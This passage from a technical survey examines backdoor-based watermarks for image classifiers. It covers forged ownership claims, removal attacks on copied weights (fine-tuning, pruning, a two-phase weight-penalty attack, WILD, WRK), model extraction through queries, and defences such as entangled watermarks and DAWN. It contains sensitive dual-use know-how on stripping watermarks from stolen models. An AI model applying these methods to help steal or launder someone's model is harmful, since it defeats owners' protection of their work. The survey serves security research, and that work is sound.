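Poursiami and colleagues avoid this mistake. They generate the key images and uniformly random labels from a secret, publish a timestamped hash of the secret, and apply the binomial test. They ran 36,000 trials with unrelated keys on each of four data sets. With 50 keys and ten classes, the formula predicts that 0.029% of unrelated models will reach the threshold of 14 matches. The observed rates on the two ten-class data sets were 0.014% and 0.042%, close to the prediction for such rare events.

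*Defending Against Ambiguity Attacks* (2026) creates new keys for every check. The owner blends one ordinary photograph with each of six versions of another, which differ only in the order of their colour channels. For each blend, a hash of the secret and the image's average colours selects 16 pixels to turn white, and the sum of their coordinates determines the label. The group counts as a match only if the model labels all six blends correctly.

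This deals with the problem of keys that have already been revealed. In the experiments, the true secret still produced matches for every new group after the researchers had revealed an earlier set. An attacker who copied the revealed pixel positions onto new photographs matched none. Two older schemes with fixed keys accepted 86% to 100% of the groups when an attacker presented the revealed keys again. A judge who checked the date and the name in the commitment would reject the repeated keys, so this result is less damaging to the older schemes than it looks. The researchers didn't test an attacker who uses the model's answers to search for working pixel positions.

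The more serious problem is that the method puts the watermark in a small add-on to the network, which the owner switches on only for verification. Ordinary users get answers from the unmarked network. If a thief copies only that network, the copy contains no watermark, and a thief who also takes the add-on can delete it. The scheme therefore gives an honest owner little help in detecting a theft, although it does make a claim harder to forge.

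All these schemes still let the claimant choose the secret, so a claimant can generate many key sets and keep whichever fits best. If the test accepts eight matches out of 20, with a false positive rate of 0.0004, about 2,400 tries will produce one success on average against a model that the claimant can query. That takes 48,000 queries, which is easy for somebody with a copy of the weights. Choi and colleagues call such guessing computationally infeasible, but their robustness tests allow a false positive rate of 1%, so about 100 seeds would be enough.

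A timestamp stops the claimant from searching for a matching secret after the suspect model appears, but Riaño and colleagues warn that the claimant can register thousands of secrets beforehand and later reveal only the one that matches. A claimant might also search for a secret that fits several stand-in models, as in the attack by Liu and colleagues. If networks trained for the same task tend to put noise images in the same class, a secret that assigns many key images to that class could match future models too. The trials by Poursiami and colleagues don't rule this out, because they drew their keys at random rather than searching for favourable ones.

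A stricter threshold makes such searches much longer. With 100 keys and ten classes, a claimant would have to try roughly 300 trillion secrets for one expected success under MPAI's threshold of 40 matches. The timestamping service could also issue a random number after the owner commits to a secret, and the owner would have to combine that number with the secret before generating the keys. Each further attempt would then require a new registration, and a judge could count the registrations.

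## Removing the watermark from a copied model

A thief who has copied a network's weights can alter them before using the network. They want it to stop giving the key images their assigned labels but still classify ordinary images correctly. Because they don't know the key images, they usually have to change the whole network and hope this damages the watermark more than the accuracy.

The owner can detect copying even if many of the keys no longer match. With 100 random keys and ten classes, a threshold of 21 matches keeps the probability of a false positive below 0.001. An attack that lowers the match rate from 100% to 50% therefore still leaves overwhelming evidence of copying. To defeat the test, the thief has to lower the match rate to 20% or less, close to the 10% expected by chance.

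### Why the key labels can fade first

A thief who fine-tunes the copy on ordinary images leaves out the loss term the owner used for the key images. If a training step makes the network worse at recognising trucks, later steps still correct it, but if a step makes the network less likely to label an abstract key image "automobile", nothing in the training loss corrects that change.

A rough calculation shows what decides whether a key survives. Let *m*(θ) be the margin of a key image, meaning the network's score for the key label minus its highest score for any other class. If the thief changes the weights by Δ, the margin changes by approximately ∇*m*(θ) · Δ. To this approximation, the key label is safe as long as

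$$\|\Delta\| < \frac{m(\theta)}{\|\nabla m(\theta)\|}.$$

A key is durable if the network gives its label by a wide margin, or if that margin depends little on the exact weights. Removal attacks are designed to move the weights further, and defences are designed to widen the margin or make it less sensitive to changes in the weights.

Fine-tuning may barely change a copied network's weights or its watermark if the thief takes small steps and trains on photographs that the network already classifies confidently. Such photographs have little influence on training.

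Pruning sets a network's smallest weights to zero. Engineers use it to make networks smaller and faster, since these weights usually contribute little to the output. A thief who prunes a copied model hopes that some of them serve only to store the key labels. But pruning also removes weights the network needs to classify ordinary images, so its accuracy may collapse before the watermark is removed.

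Security researchers have also developed methods for removing malicious backdoors. Fine-pruning removes units that stay inactive on ordinary images, because these may exist only for the backdoor, and then fine-tunes the network to restore its accuracy. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that triggers the backdoor and trains the network to ignore it. Neural Cleanse suits watermarks based on a logo better than those based on separately labelled abstract pictures.

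### The early tests of durability

Adi and colleagues assumed a well-equipped thief, with as many training images and epochs as the owner had used. They tried four kinds of fine-tuning:

1. Train only the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into scores for the classes.
2. Train all the layers.
3. Replace the output layer's weights with random numbers and train only that layer.
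4. Replace the output layer's weights with random numbers and train all the layers.

A watermark trained in from the start had roughly the same match rate after each of the four procedures. A watermark added to a finished model did equally well at best, and on CIFAR-100 the fourth procedure greatly reduced its match rate. Adi and colleagues suggest that a network trained on the key set from the start may store it much as it stores its ordinary training data. Fine-tuning on ordinary images would then help preserve the key set.

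Adi and colleagues gave the thief in these experiments plenty of data, but fine-tuned with the last learning rate of the original training, which was 100 times smaller than the first. The tests show that a watermark can survive careful further training, but they do not show that it survives a thief who disturbs the network and then repairs it.

They also retrained marked networks for a different task, which changes the weights more. They replaced the output layer and trained for 20 epochs on STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes. The match rate was still 72% for a network originally trained on CIFAR-10 and 62% for one trained on CIFAR-100. For a marked ImageNet network, the match rate was 100% after further training on ImageNet and 24% after retraining on CIFAR-10.

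All these match rates are far above chance, but measuring them after a change of task required restoring the original output layer, which an owner who can only query a service can't do. Those results show that the memory of the key set persisted inside the network, but they don't show that black-box verification would have detected it.

Darvish Rouhani and colleagues tested how much pruning the DeepSigns key set could withstand. They set the smallest weights in each layer to zero and fine-tuned the rest. The watermark remained detectable with up to 60% of the weights pruned on MNIST and 35% on CIFAR-10. The white-box version of DeepSigns was much more robust, tolerating 90% pruning on MNIST and 99% on CIFAR-10.

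They also fine-tuned three marked networks on the original training data for 50, 100 and 200 epochs, and the test detected the key set every time. With the larger CIFAR-10 network, a thief would have lost two to four points of accuracy without removing the watermark. The smaller one scored 81.46% on test images before fine-tuning, and the paper gives its accuracy afterwards as 98.6%, which is probably a mistake or refers to the training images. The paper also reports only whether the test succeeded, so readers can't distinguish a copy with eight matches out of 20 from one with all 20.

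### Disturbing the network and repairing it

Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, separated the attack into two phases. In the first, the thief trains the copy with a strong penalty on large weights:

$$L_{\text{thief}}(\theta) = L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta) + \mu\|\theta\|^2.$$

The penalty pulls every weight towards zero. The ordinary loss counteracts this for weights the network needs for photographs, but nothing counteracts it for weights that serve only the key labels. The network also loses some accuracy in this phase, and the second phase restores it by fine-tuning without the penalty.

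The thief doesn't need labelled data to remove the watermark. Shafieinejad and colleagues gave the owner half of the training images and the thief the other half without labels. The thief then used the stolen network to label its half.

For a CIFAR-10 network with 100 abstract key images, the attack took 33 minutes, compared with 112 minutes to train the marked network. Training from random weights on the stolen network's answers took 158 minutes to reach the same accuracy as the attack. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, this accuracy was at most 3.7 points below the marked networks' accuracy. Running the two-phase attack for 190 minutes could reduce the gap to 0.9 points.

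A thief starting from the stolen weights succeeded almost five times as fast as one starting from random weights, so the stolen weights were still useful after the attack had removed most of the watermark. This difference in speed undermines the assumption in Adi and colleagues' security theorem that removing the backdoor takes as much work as training from scratch.

It isn't clear how much of the watermark remained. Shafieinejad and colleagues report at most 13% on CIFAR-10, but their definition subtracts the matches expected by chance, and they don't apply it consistently. The figure could mean either 13 or about 23 matches out of 100. An owner who needs 21 matches to prove ownership would succeed only if the higher number is right.

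The experiment also gave the thief an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers ended the first phase when the match rate was low enough, and a real thief has no key set with which to measure it. As a substitute, they propose a classifier that recognises marked networks from their weights and activations. It separated marked from unmarked MNIST networks perfectly, but in one experiment it had to be trained on 294 example networks. Someone with the data and time to train hundreds of accurate networks has little reason to steal one. The reported tests also covered only stamped and noisy key images, not abstract ones.

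### Removal with a fraction of the training data

A thief may have much less than half of the training data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) showed in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* that 10% can be enough to remove the watermark for some key sets. Their method, WILD, covers random parts of ordinary photographs with noise and trains the network to still recognise the objects. A penalty also keeps the network's internal features for a covered photograph close to those for the original. The network therefore learns to rely less on any one part of an image, including a part that might contain a logo.

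One test of WILD used a CIFAR-10 network marked with Adi and colleagues' 100 abstract images, but with every image labelled "airplane". With 10% of the training data, one version of WILD reduced the match rate from 100% to 15%, and accuracy fell from 91.69% to 87.12%. With 20% of the data, the match rate was 14% and the accuracy 89.06%. More data mainly helped preserve accuracy, and the match rate was still 17% with 40% of the data.

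Watermarks that used abstract images were harder to remove than those that used stamped images. With 20% of the data, the same version of WILD reduced the match rate for stamped images to below 7%. The difference is to be expected, because WILD imitates stamps by covering parts of photographs. Liu and colleagues did not test abstract images with random labels, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about Adi and colleagues' scheme.

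A comparison with an earlier method, REFIT, shows how much watermark removal depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. REFIT fine-tunes the network but discourages changes to weights that are important for its normal task. With 20% of the data and the lowest of three learning rates, the match rate of the abstract images stayed at 100%. At the highest rate, five times as large, the match rate was 22% and accuracy was about two points lower. A watermark that survives fine-tuning at one learning rate may therefore disappear at another, so an evaluation has to try several.

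### Damaged watermarks that still count as evidence

*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested 11 key-set schemes on five image collections, producing 55 marked networks. The thief in these tests had half of the test set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10) and no training data. To preserve accuracy, the thief added images from an unrelated collection and used the stolen network to label them.

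Ten epochs of fine-tuning on these images reduced the match rate below 10% in 19 of the 55 networks, and below 80% in 36. These counts exclude copies that lost more than 5% of their accuracy. Earlier papers had already tested eight of the 11 schemes against fine-tuning, so Lee and colleagues conclude that those tests were too weak.

Another test involved a better-informed thief, who knows how the owner made the key images but doesn't have them. This thief trains a second network to produce imitations that trigger the stolen network's wrong answers. The thief then fine-tunes the stolen network on the imitations with different labels, hoping it will unlearn the real keys too.

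The table compares the results for two schemes with the number of matches out of 100 random keys that an owner would need to keep the false-positive probability below 0.001.

| Data set | Classes | Matches needed | Adi and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning | Adi and colleagues, with imitation keys | DeepSigns, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 21 | 51% | 45% | 11% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 43 | 9 | 51% | 83% | 1% |
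| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21 | 60% | 54% | 8% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 6 | 26% | 23% | 0% |

Lee and colleagues try minimum match rates from 10% to 80% because they find it hard to say how many matches prove ownership. For random labels, the binomial formula gives that number. The watermark of Adi and colleagues lost up to three quarters of its matches. It would still have passed a test based on the formula in all ten cases, but would have failed in seven with a threshold of 80%.

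After fine-tuning, the DeepSigns networks matched their key labels about as often as an unrelated network would, and Lee and colleagues report that the attack succeeded against all five. In the original paper, however, the watermark withstood 200 epochs of fine-tuning. The choice of fine-tuning images probably explains much of the difference. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues used data the network had already learned, while Lee and colleagues used new images, which change the network more. DeepSigns also adds its keys to a model that is already trained, and Adi and colleagues had found such watermarks easier to remove.

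Imitation keys hardly helped against Adi and colleagues' random labels, but they were very effective against some other schemes. One of these, by Jialong Zhang and colleagues, uses unrelated images as keys and typically gives them all the same label, so a few good imitations can reveal the whole rule. Ordinary fine-tuning left this scheme's match rates at 92.8% or higher on all five data sets, but fine-tuning with imitations reduced the rate on CIFAR-10 from 99% to 17%.

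A shared label may therefore survive better when a thief fine-tunes the model without knowing the scheme, while separate random labels may survive better when the thief knows it. A network could store a shared label as one simple rule, such as "unfamiliar images are airplanes", but 100 random labels require 100 separate exceptions. However, Lee and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the labels, and the two schemes also used different images.

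A thief's attempts to preserve accuracy can also preserve the watermark. On the traffic-sign network with unrelated key images, even the imitation attack left a match rate of 99.8%. Leaving out the extra images that the stolen network had labelled reduced the rate to 0% without a loss of accuracy. These images were ordinary photographs rather than traffic signs, so the stolen network's labels for them may have carried some of its planted behaviour into the copy.

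Pruning was a much weaker attack. Lee and colleagues pruned up to 80% of the weights in the fully connected layers, and only seven of the 55 networks fell below a match rate of 80% while remaining accurate enough to use. The lowest match rate for Adi and colleagues' scheme was 73%.

### Eleven schemes against one set of attacks

Lukas and colleagues' comparison of 11 watermarking schemes provides the strongest evidence that thieves can remove these watermarks. They collected 29 attacks of three kinds. Some alter the images before they reach the network, some change the stolen network's weights, and some train a new network on the stolen network's outputs.

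An attack succeeded if it brought the match rate below the decision threshold and reduced accuracy by at most five percentage points. The CIFAR-10 network used as the benchmark for unmarked quality had an accuracy of 94.2%, so a five-point loss would nearly double its error rate, from 5.8% to 10.8%. The attacks reduced accuracy by much less than that, so the conclusions don't depend on this generous limit.

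For attacks that change the weights, the owner had two thirds of the training data and the thief had the remaining third, which for ImageNet is more than 400,000 images. For attacks that train a new network, the thief had all the training images but not their labels.

Lukas and colleagues let both sides choose their settings. Let *V*(*d*, *a*) be the accuracy of the thief's copy when the owner uses settings *d* and the thief uses attack *a*, or zero if the attack fails. The owner wants to minimise this value and the thief to maximise it, so the outcome is

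$$\min_d \max_a V(d,a).$$

A scheme is robust only if the owner can find settings for which the outcome is zero. This criterion prevents a scheme from looking weak merely because the researchers configured it badly. The criterion also assumes that the thief knows which attack will work, although a real thief can't measure the match rate. The results therefore describe what a thief could achieve with good choices or good luck.

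No scheme withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, a thief could remove any of the watermarks and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, the loss was at most two points for ten of the eleven schemes and three points for the eleventh, by Jia and colleagues. Changing the model's weights was enough to defeat every scheme on both data sets, except that of Jia and colleagues on ImageNet.

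No single attack removed every watermark on both data sets, so a thief who didn't know which scheme the owner had used might choose the wrong attack. Every watermark was removed on both data sets by combining transfer learning, which adapts a network trained on other images to imitate the stolen one, with label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain of its answers. The paper is inconsistent about CIFAR-10, stating both that transfer learning alone removed all 11 watermarks and that only a different attack removed the scheme called DAWN.

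The attacks were cheap. Transfer learning took 23 hours on ImageNet and cost about $10, less than a quarter of the cost of training a network from scratch. On CIFAR-10 it took about 24 minutes, which would have cost 17 cents. Attacks that only changed the weights were generally faster. Computing costs therefore don't deter a thief, though having to find suitable images might.

Lukas and colleagues tested only the white-box version of DeepSigns. They could remove its message by reordering the units within a layer, which scrambles a message stored in the activations. Reordering leaves the network's answers unchanged, so it could not affect a key set. The results for the scheme of Adi and colleagues are therefore the closest evidence in this comparison on randomly labelled keys.

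The two-phase attack of Shafieinejad and colleagues removed Adi's watermark on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Adi's was the only one of the 11 watermarks removed on both. The watermark would have survived with just 16 matches out of 100 on CIFAR-10 or a single match on ImageNet, so the attack must have erased practically all of it.

Lukas and colleagues designed an attack on watermarks stored in the weights that shifts the weights and then fine-tunes the model. It also removed the random-key watermark on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet. Neural Cleanse did not remove the watermark on either data set, which fits the idea that random keys have no common pattern. Keys made from unrelated images with one shared label survived the two-phase attack on both data sets. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, these keys had also survived ordinary fine-tuning better than random ones.

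Lukas and colleagues added the key set by fine-tuning a trained model. Adi and colleagues had already found that a watermark added this way was easier to remove than one trained in from the start, so the comparison didn't test the scheme at its strongest. But Shafieinejad and colleagues appear to have trained their key set in from the start, and their attack still removed most of the watermark. Training with the key set from the start makes removal harder, but there is little reason to think it prevents it.

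### Building a more durable watermark

Namba and Sakuma (2019) tried to protect the watermark by storing it in large weights. Their method, exponential weighting, replaces each weight θ<sub>i</sub> during embedding with

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i \, \frac{e^{T|\theta_i|}}{\max_j e^{T|\theta_j|}},$$

where *T* controls the strength of the effect. If the largest weight is 1 and *T* is 10, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.003, while the largest remains unchanged. The network then has to learn the key labels with its large weights, because the small ones hardly affect its answers. Pruning the small weights should do little harm to the watermark.

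In Lee and colleagues' pruning test, the match rate with exponential weighting was at least 92% on four of the five data sets, but only 4% on TinyImageNet. Adi and colleagues' scheme, without this protection, kept 74% there. Fine-tuning did more damage to exponential weighting, leaving match rates of 0% to 6%. Some of these copies may have lost too much accuracy to be useful, but the results provide no evidence that large weights protect a key set against further training.

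The main weakness of exponential weighting may be its choice of keys, which are wrongly labelled images from the same source as the training data. When a thief fine-tunes the network on correctly labelled photographs of frogs, those labels directly contradict a key in which a similar frog is labelled "truck". An abstract picture labelled "truck" is less vulnerable to fine-tuning because few ordinary photographs resemble it.

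Gan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, dealt with the effect of weight changes more directly. They found that many networks without the watermark lie close to a marked network in the space of possible weights. A thief can reach one of them with a small change. During training, their method looks for the nearby weights that damage the watermark most and teaches the network to return the key labels there too. In outline, it minimises

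$$L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} L_{\text{key}}(\theta+\delta),$$

where *r* is the size of the neighbourhood. This corresponds to making the right-hand side of the first inequality larger, so that the thief has to move further before the key labels change. In their experiments, it improved survival against a range of removal attacks. The weakness is that the training covers only a limited neighbourhood, whereas the first phase of Shafieinejad and colleagues' attack is meant to take the weights far from where they started.

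In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) wanted a guarantee against every change to the weights up to a certain size, not just against the attacks they had tried. They make many copies of the network, add random noise to each copy's weights, and measure each copy's match rate. The median of these rates changes more predictably than the match rate of any single network.

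Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and a thief moves the weights by a total distance of at most *r*. The median match rate after the attack is at least the Φ(−*r*/σ) quantile of the match rates before it, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *r* equals σ, this is the 16th percentile. So if only 16% of the noisy copies have a match rate below 80%, no attack that moves the weights by σ or less can reduce the median below 80%. In practice, the owner has to estimate the percentile from a finite number of copies, which adds a small margin of error.

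The guarantee applies only to white-box verification, because the owner has to add noise to the suspect model's weights. It doesn't cover a key-set test that only sends queries, or a thief who moves the weights further than *r*. A network trained from a new starting point can be just as accurate with weights far outside any certified distance.

The more recent tests don't resolve the problem, because they use milder attacks or different keys. The watermark in MPAI's 2026 specification survived further training, but Adi and colleagues' watermark had passed a similar test in 2018, and stronger attacks later removed it. MPAI counts its pruning test as a removal, but the match rate after pruning was 30%, which would still be strong evidence of copying with 100 random keys and ten classes.

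Hu and colleagues report a 99.5% detection rate for TOPMark, averaged over attempts to remove it. The average would also be 99.5% if 20 attacks were tried equally often and 19 always failed while one succeeded 10% of the time. A thief needs only one successful attack, which is why Lukas and colleagues score each scheme by its worst result. TOPMark also doesn't rely on the model's top answer, as randomly labelled keys do, so its durability is weak evidence of theirs.

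## Copying the model through its outputs

A thief can copy a model without obtaining its weights. In model extraction, the thief sends images to the owner's online service, records the answers, and trains a new network on them. The answers replace labels that the thief would otherwise have to pay for. Someone who steals the weights has to remove the watermark already in them, but an extracted network starts without the key labels and usually has little chance to learn them.

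### Why the key labels stay behind

Suppose that the service classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, and that the owner has planted 100 abstract pictures with random labels. An extraction then goes as follows:

1. The thief collects ordinary photographs of frogs, trucks and so on, without labels.
2. The thief sends them to the service. Planting the key set hardly changed the model's accuracy, so its answers are almost the same as an unmarked model's.
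3. The thief trains a new network to reproduce these answers. The training loss covers only the photographs.
4. The owner later sends the new network an abstract picture with the key label "automobile". Nothing in the training favoured that label, so the network returns it only by chance, about one time in ten.

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer 1 if their sum is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. As a watermark, it must also answer 1 whenever *x*<sub>2</sub> is −1, a value that never occurs in normal use. With *R*(*z*) = max(0, *z*), the marked network computes

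$$R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2+2) + 1$$

and answers 1 if the result is positive. For normal inputs this simplifies to *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1, which is correct. For *x*<sub>2</sub> = −1 it simplifies to *x*<sub>1</sub>, so the answer is 1, as the owner wants.

A thief who queries this network with normal inputs ends up with a copy that computes approximately 0.96*x*<sub>1</sub> + 1.08*R*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) − 1. The copy works well, but for *x*<sub>2</sub> = −1 its result is at most −0.04, so it answers 0. Many rules fit the answers the thief collected, and nothing in those answers favours the one with the watermark.

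### The data and time a thief needs

Lukas and colleagues' removal attacks included extraction, which means training a new network from scratch on the marked model's answers. Extraction removed the watermark based on Adi and colleagues' randomly labelled key set on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whether or not the new network had the same design as the original. It also removed the three types of watermark whose key images all share one label.

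Data is a bigger obstacle than computing time. On CIFAR-10, a successful attack from scratch needed about 20,000 unlabelled images, or 40% of the training set. Transfer learning, which starts from a network trained on other images, needed only about 5,000. On ImageNet, both methods needed at least 500,000 images. Transfer learning took less than half as long as training an unmarked model from scratch.

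A thief can't substitute just any photographs that are easy to find. Lukas and colleagues trained copies only on answers to images from a different collection. On CIFAR-10, almost all the watermarks survived, including Adi and colleagues' random labels. The ImageNet copies were too inaccurate to be useful. The watermarks may have survived because unusual queries come closer to the key images and so reveal more of the planted behaviour.

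### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues try to make the watermark part of what a thief has to copy. They noticed that a conventionally marked network uses partly separate units for its ordinary task and for recognising the watermark. In a small network for handwritten digits, stamped images activated fewer units than ordinary digits did, and different ones. A thief who queries the network with ordinary digits therefore learns little about the units that recognise the stamp. Their method, called entangling, trains the network to use the same units for both tasks.

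The owner might stamp a small square on images of the digit 1 and label them all "9". The stamp must not make the image look like the target class. A horizontal line near the top of a 1, for example, could turn it into a 7, and honest models would then match the label "7". The owner next trains the network to process the stamped 1s and real 9s in similar ways, using the soft nearest neighbour loss to measure how well the two groups mix. If *h*<sub>i</sub> is the list of activations for image *i* in some layer, and *g*<sub>i</sub> is the group the image belongs to, the loss for *N* images is

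$$S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; g_j = g_i} e^{-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{j \ne i} e^{-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/T}}.$$

The fraction compares an image's closeness to its own group with its closeness to all the images, and *T* sets how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. If the groups form two distant clusters, the fraction is close to 1 and *S* is close to 0. If two large groups of equal size mix completely, the fraction is about 1/2 and *S* is about 0.69. The owner wants a high value and therefore subtracts *S* from the usual loss:

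$$L = L_{\text{labels}} - \kappa \sum_{\text{layers}} S.$$

The weight κ balances the watermark's durability against the model's accuracy. Training alternates between ordinary batches, where κ is zero, and batches that mix stamped 1s with real 9s.

To test the method, Jia and colleagues extracted each model by having it label its own training images. The table compares entangled watermarks with conventional ones that used stamped images and one target class. The match rates shown are the scores minus those of unmarked models.

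| Task | Accuracy of marked model, conventional | Accuracy of marked model, entangled | Match rate after extraction, conventional | Match rate after extraction, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.03% | 98.91% | 0.31% | 65.68% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 90.48% | 90.31% | 8.96% | 58.10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 91.64% | 88.33% | 5.68% | 24.63% |
| Spoken commands | 98.11% | 97.50% | 3.55% | 41.65% |
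| CIFAR-10 | 85.82% | 85.41% | 7.83% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.11% | 53.85% | 8.31% | 21.55% |

Honest users lose 0.81 percentage points of accuracy on average, but 3.3 points with the ResNet design. The owner also has to train on 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

The first four rows are good evidence for entangling. The CIFAR rows are less convincing because the marked models never learned the conventional watermark. On CIFAR-100 its match rate was 8.37% before extraction and 8.31% afterwards, so extraction removed almost nothing. The entangled CIFAR-10 watermark was also weak, with a match rate of 25.74% in the marked model itself.

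Entangling requires the owner to give up independent random labels. All the key images carry the same stamp and label, because the network needs a whole class to mix them with. Jia and colleagues calculate that fewer than 100 queries are enough to claim a copy with 95% confidence, assuming that an unmarked model gives the target label no more often than random guessing would. On ImageNet, however, Lukas and colleagues had to set the decision threshold at 16.4%, compared with 0.7% for random labels. Their key images were stamped tiger sharks labelled "hammerhead", and unmarked models probably confuse these two sharks fairly often. Similar classes are easier to entangle, but they produce more false positives.

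A thief who knows the method can reverse the sign of κ during extraction to pull the two groups apart. Jia and colleagues tested this attack with a thief who knew everything except the two classes. On Fashion-MNIST, the match rate fell from 48.81% to 6.34% when the thief guessed the classes correctly, and to 22.82% otherwise. With ten classes there are 90 possible pairs, so a correct guess is unlikely, and trying them all would mean training 90 networks.

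Transfer learning was a simpler way to defeat the method. Lukas and colleagues found that it removed the entangled watermark on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The watermark survived on both data sets when the thief trained a network of the same design from scratch, but training a different design from scratch removed it on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that the watermark is stored in low-level features, such as detectors for edges and textures. A network trained from scratch has to learn these from the marked model's outputs, whereas a pre-trained network already has its own. Liu and colleagues also made successful false claims with this scheme, so it doesn't protect against dishonest accusers.

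### Turning the thief's queries into the key set

If the thief never asks about the owner's key images, the owner can make key images out of the ones the thief does ask about. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, leave the model unmarked and add software that falsifies a small share of its answers. A client who trains a network on these answers teaches it the false labels too. The software handles each query as follows:

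1. Combine the image with a secret key and hash them into 256 bits that look random.
2. Read half of the bits as a number between 0 and 2<sup>128</sup>. If it is below *r* × 2<sup>128</sup>, where *r* is the desired share of false answers, falsify this answer. Otherwise return the model's real answer.
3. To falsify an answer, use the other half of the bits to shuffle the probabilities of the likeliest classes, so that a wrong class comes out on top.
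4. Add the image and its false label to the client's key set, and publish a commitment to it.

The same image always gets the same answer, so a thief learns nothing by repeating a query or sending it from another account. But changing one pixel would normally change the hash, and the resulting change of answer would expose the false label. Szyller and colleagues therefore propose hashing a simplified version of the activations in a middle layer, which small changes to the image usually don't affect. They tested this protection separately on MNIST but left it out of their extraction experiments.

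Each client receives different false answers, so the owner can also use the key set to identify who extracted the model. With a million clients, the owner needs a very strict test to avoid accidental matches. For ten classes, Szyller and colleagues use 109 keys and require a match on more than half. If the labels were uniformly random, an unrelated model would pass any one of these tests with a probability of about 2 × 10<sup>−26</sup>.

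The share of false answers depends on how many queries a thief needs. It is 0.43% for an MNIST model that a thief could extract with 25,600 queries, and 0.07% for a CIFAR-10 model that takes 160,000. These rates barely affect average accuracy, but the owner is deliberately giving honest clients some wrong answers that they can't recognise. That may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but it would be hard to justify to a hospital. If a thief spreads the queries over many accounts, the owner has to falsify more answers. To identify each of 35 accomplices, the owner would need a rate 35 times as high, although for one model with 256 classes it would still be below 1%.

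Szyller and colleagues tried two extraction methods on six models. One generates artificial images from a few real ones, and the other sends 100,000 assorted ImageNet photographs. The copies matched between 71% and 100% of the false labels, enough to support an ownership claim in every case. The high match rates make sense because these keys, unlike the owner's abstract pictures, are part of the thief's training data.

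The thief can get rid of the false labels by extracting the model twice. The first copy gives no deliberately false answers to new images, so a second network trained on those answers is unlikely to learn the old false labels. Doing this with another 100,000 photographs lowered the match rates of three large models to between 10% and 18%, and reduced their accuracy by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Fine-tuning the first copy on such answers worked about as well. Thieves with few real images lost much more accuracy, and Szyller and colleagues conclude that DAWN protects only against such thieves.

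They may be too pessimistic about the 256-class model, which still matched 22.58% of its keys after fine-tuning. The published percentages fit a key set of 31 images, so 22.58% is seven matches. If the labels were uniformly random, an unrelated model would match seven or more with a probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. The true figure is probably higher because DAWN picks its false labels from the most likely classes, but the result could still be strong evidence against a client the owner already suspected.

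Lukas and colleagues defeated DAWN with a single extraction. The thief sends three randomly cropped or otherwise altered versions of each photograph and averages the answers. If one version triggers a false answer, the other two are likely to outweigh it. This removed the watermark on CIFAR-10, where ordinary extraction had failed. Ordinary extraction was enough on ImageNet. DAWN also doesn't protect against a thief who steals the weights, because the service's own model contains no watermark.

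### Newer designs

More recent work has tested whether a watermark can survive extraction and then a removal attack on the extracted copy. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested four existing schemes on CIFAR-10. The thief could send 25,000 queries, and the unmarked model was 93.55% accurate.

| Scheme | Accuracy of marked model | Match rate of unmarked model | Match rate of marked model | Match rate after extraction (two methods) |
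|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled watermark | 91.98% | 17.53% | 99.88% | 99.65%, 99.32% |
| Margin-based watermark | 73.77% | 10.00% | 100% | 10.00%, 10.00% |
| MEA-Defender | 85.93% | 0.96% | 96.50% | 99.20%, 99.14% |
| Blended pattern | 93.55% | 1.53% | 99.85% | 42.96%, 39.44% |

The margin-based scheme is the closest of the four to randomly labelled keys. Zhu, Liang and colleagues report in *Reliable Model Watermarking* that the scheme's key images have wrong labels with no common pattern, and that extra training pushes them further from the boundaries between classes. The wider margin was supposed to help the labels survive extraction, but here the match rate fell to chance. The marked model also lost 20 points of accuracy, mainly because the scheme doesn't work with data augmentation, the routine practice of training on altered copies of each image.

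MEA-Defender makes each key image by combining images from two classes, which ties the watermark to features the thief has to copy. Like the entangled watermark, it survived extraction almost perfectly. The entangled watermark did much better here than in the original paper, but its keys matched 17.53% of the time on an unmarked model, well above the 10% that Jia and colleagues treated as an upper limit.

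Xiao and colleagues then designed WRK, an attack that removes watermarks of this kind. Stamped key images lie just across a class boundary from the ordinary images they came from, so the attack disrupts the areas around those boundaries. It takes a small set of ordinary images, changes them enough that the network misclassifies them, gives them random labels, and fine-tunes the network on the changed and original images. It also resets the output layer and pushes its weights away from their old values. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, the attack lowered every scheme's match rate below that of an unmarked model. For the entangled watermark, accuracy fell by only 0.54%.

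The same paper proposes class-feature watermarks, which don't use stamped images. The owner collects varied images from outside the model's subject and trains the network to treat them all as one class. The training is designed to make the network process these images much as it processes ordinary ones, so that extraction copies the behaviour too. It also keeps their activations close together, because extraction would otherwise scatter them and weaken the watermark. After extraction followed by WRK, the match rate was at least 70.15% in all the domains tested.

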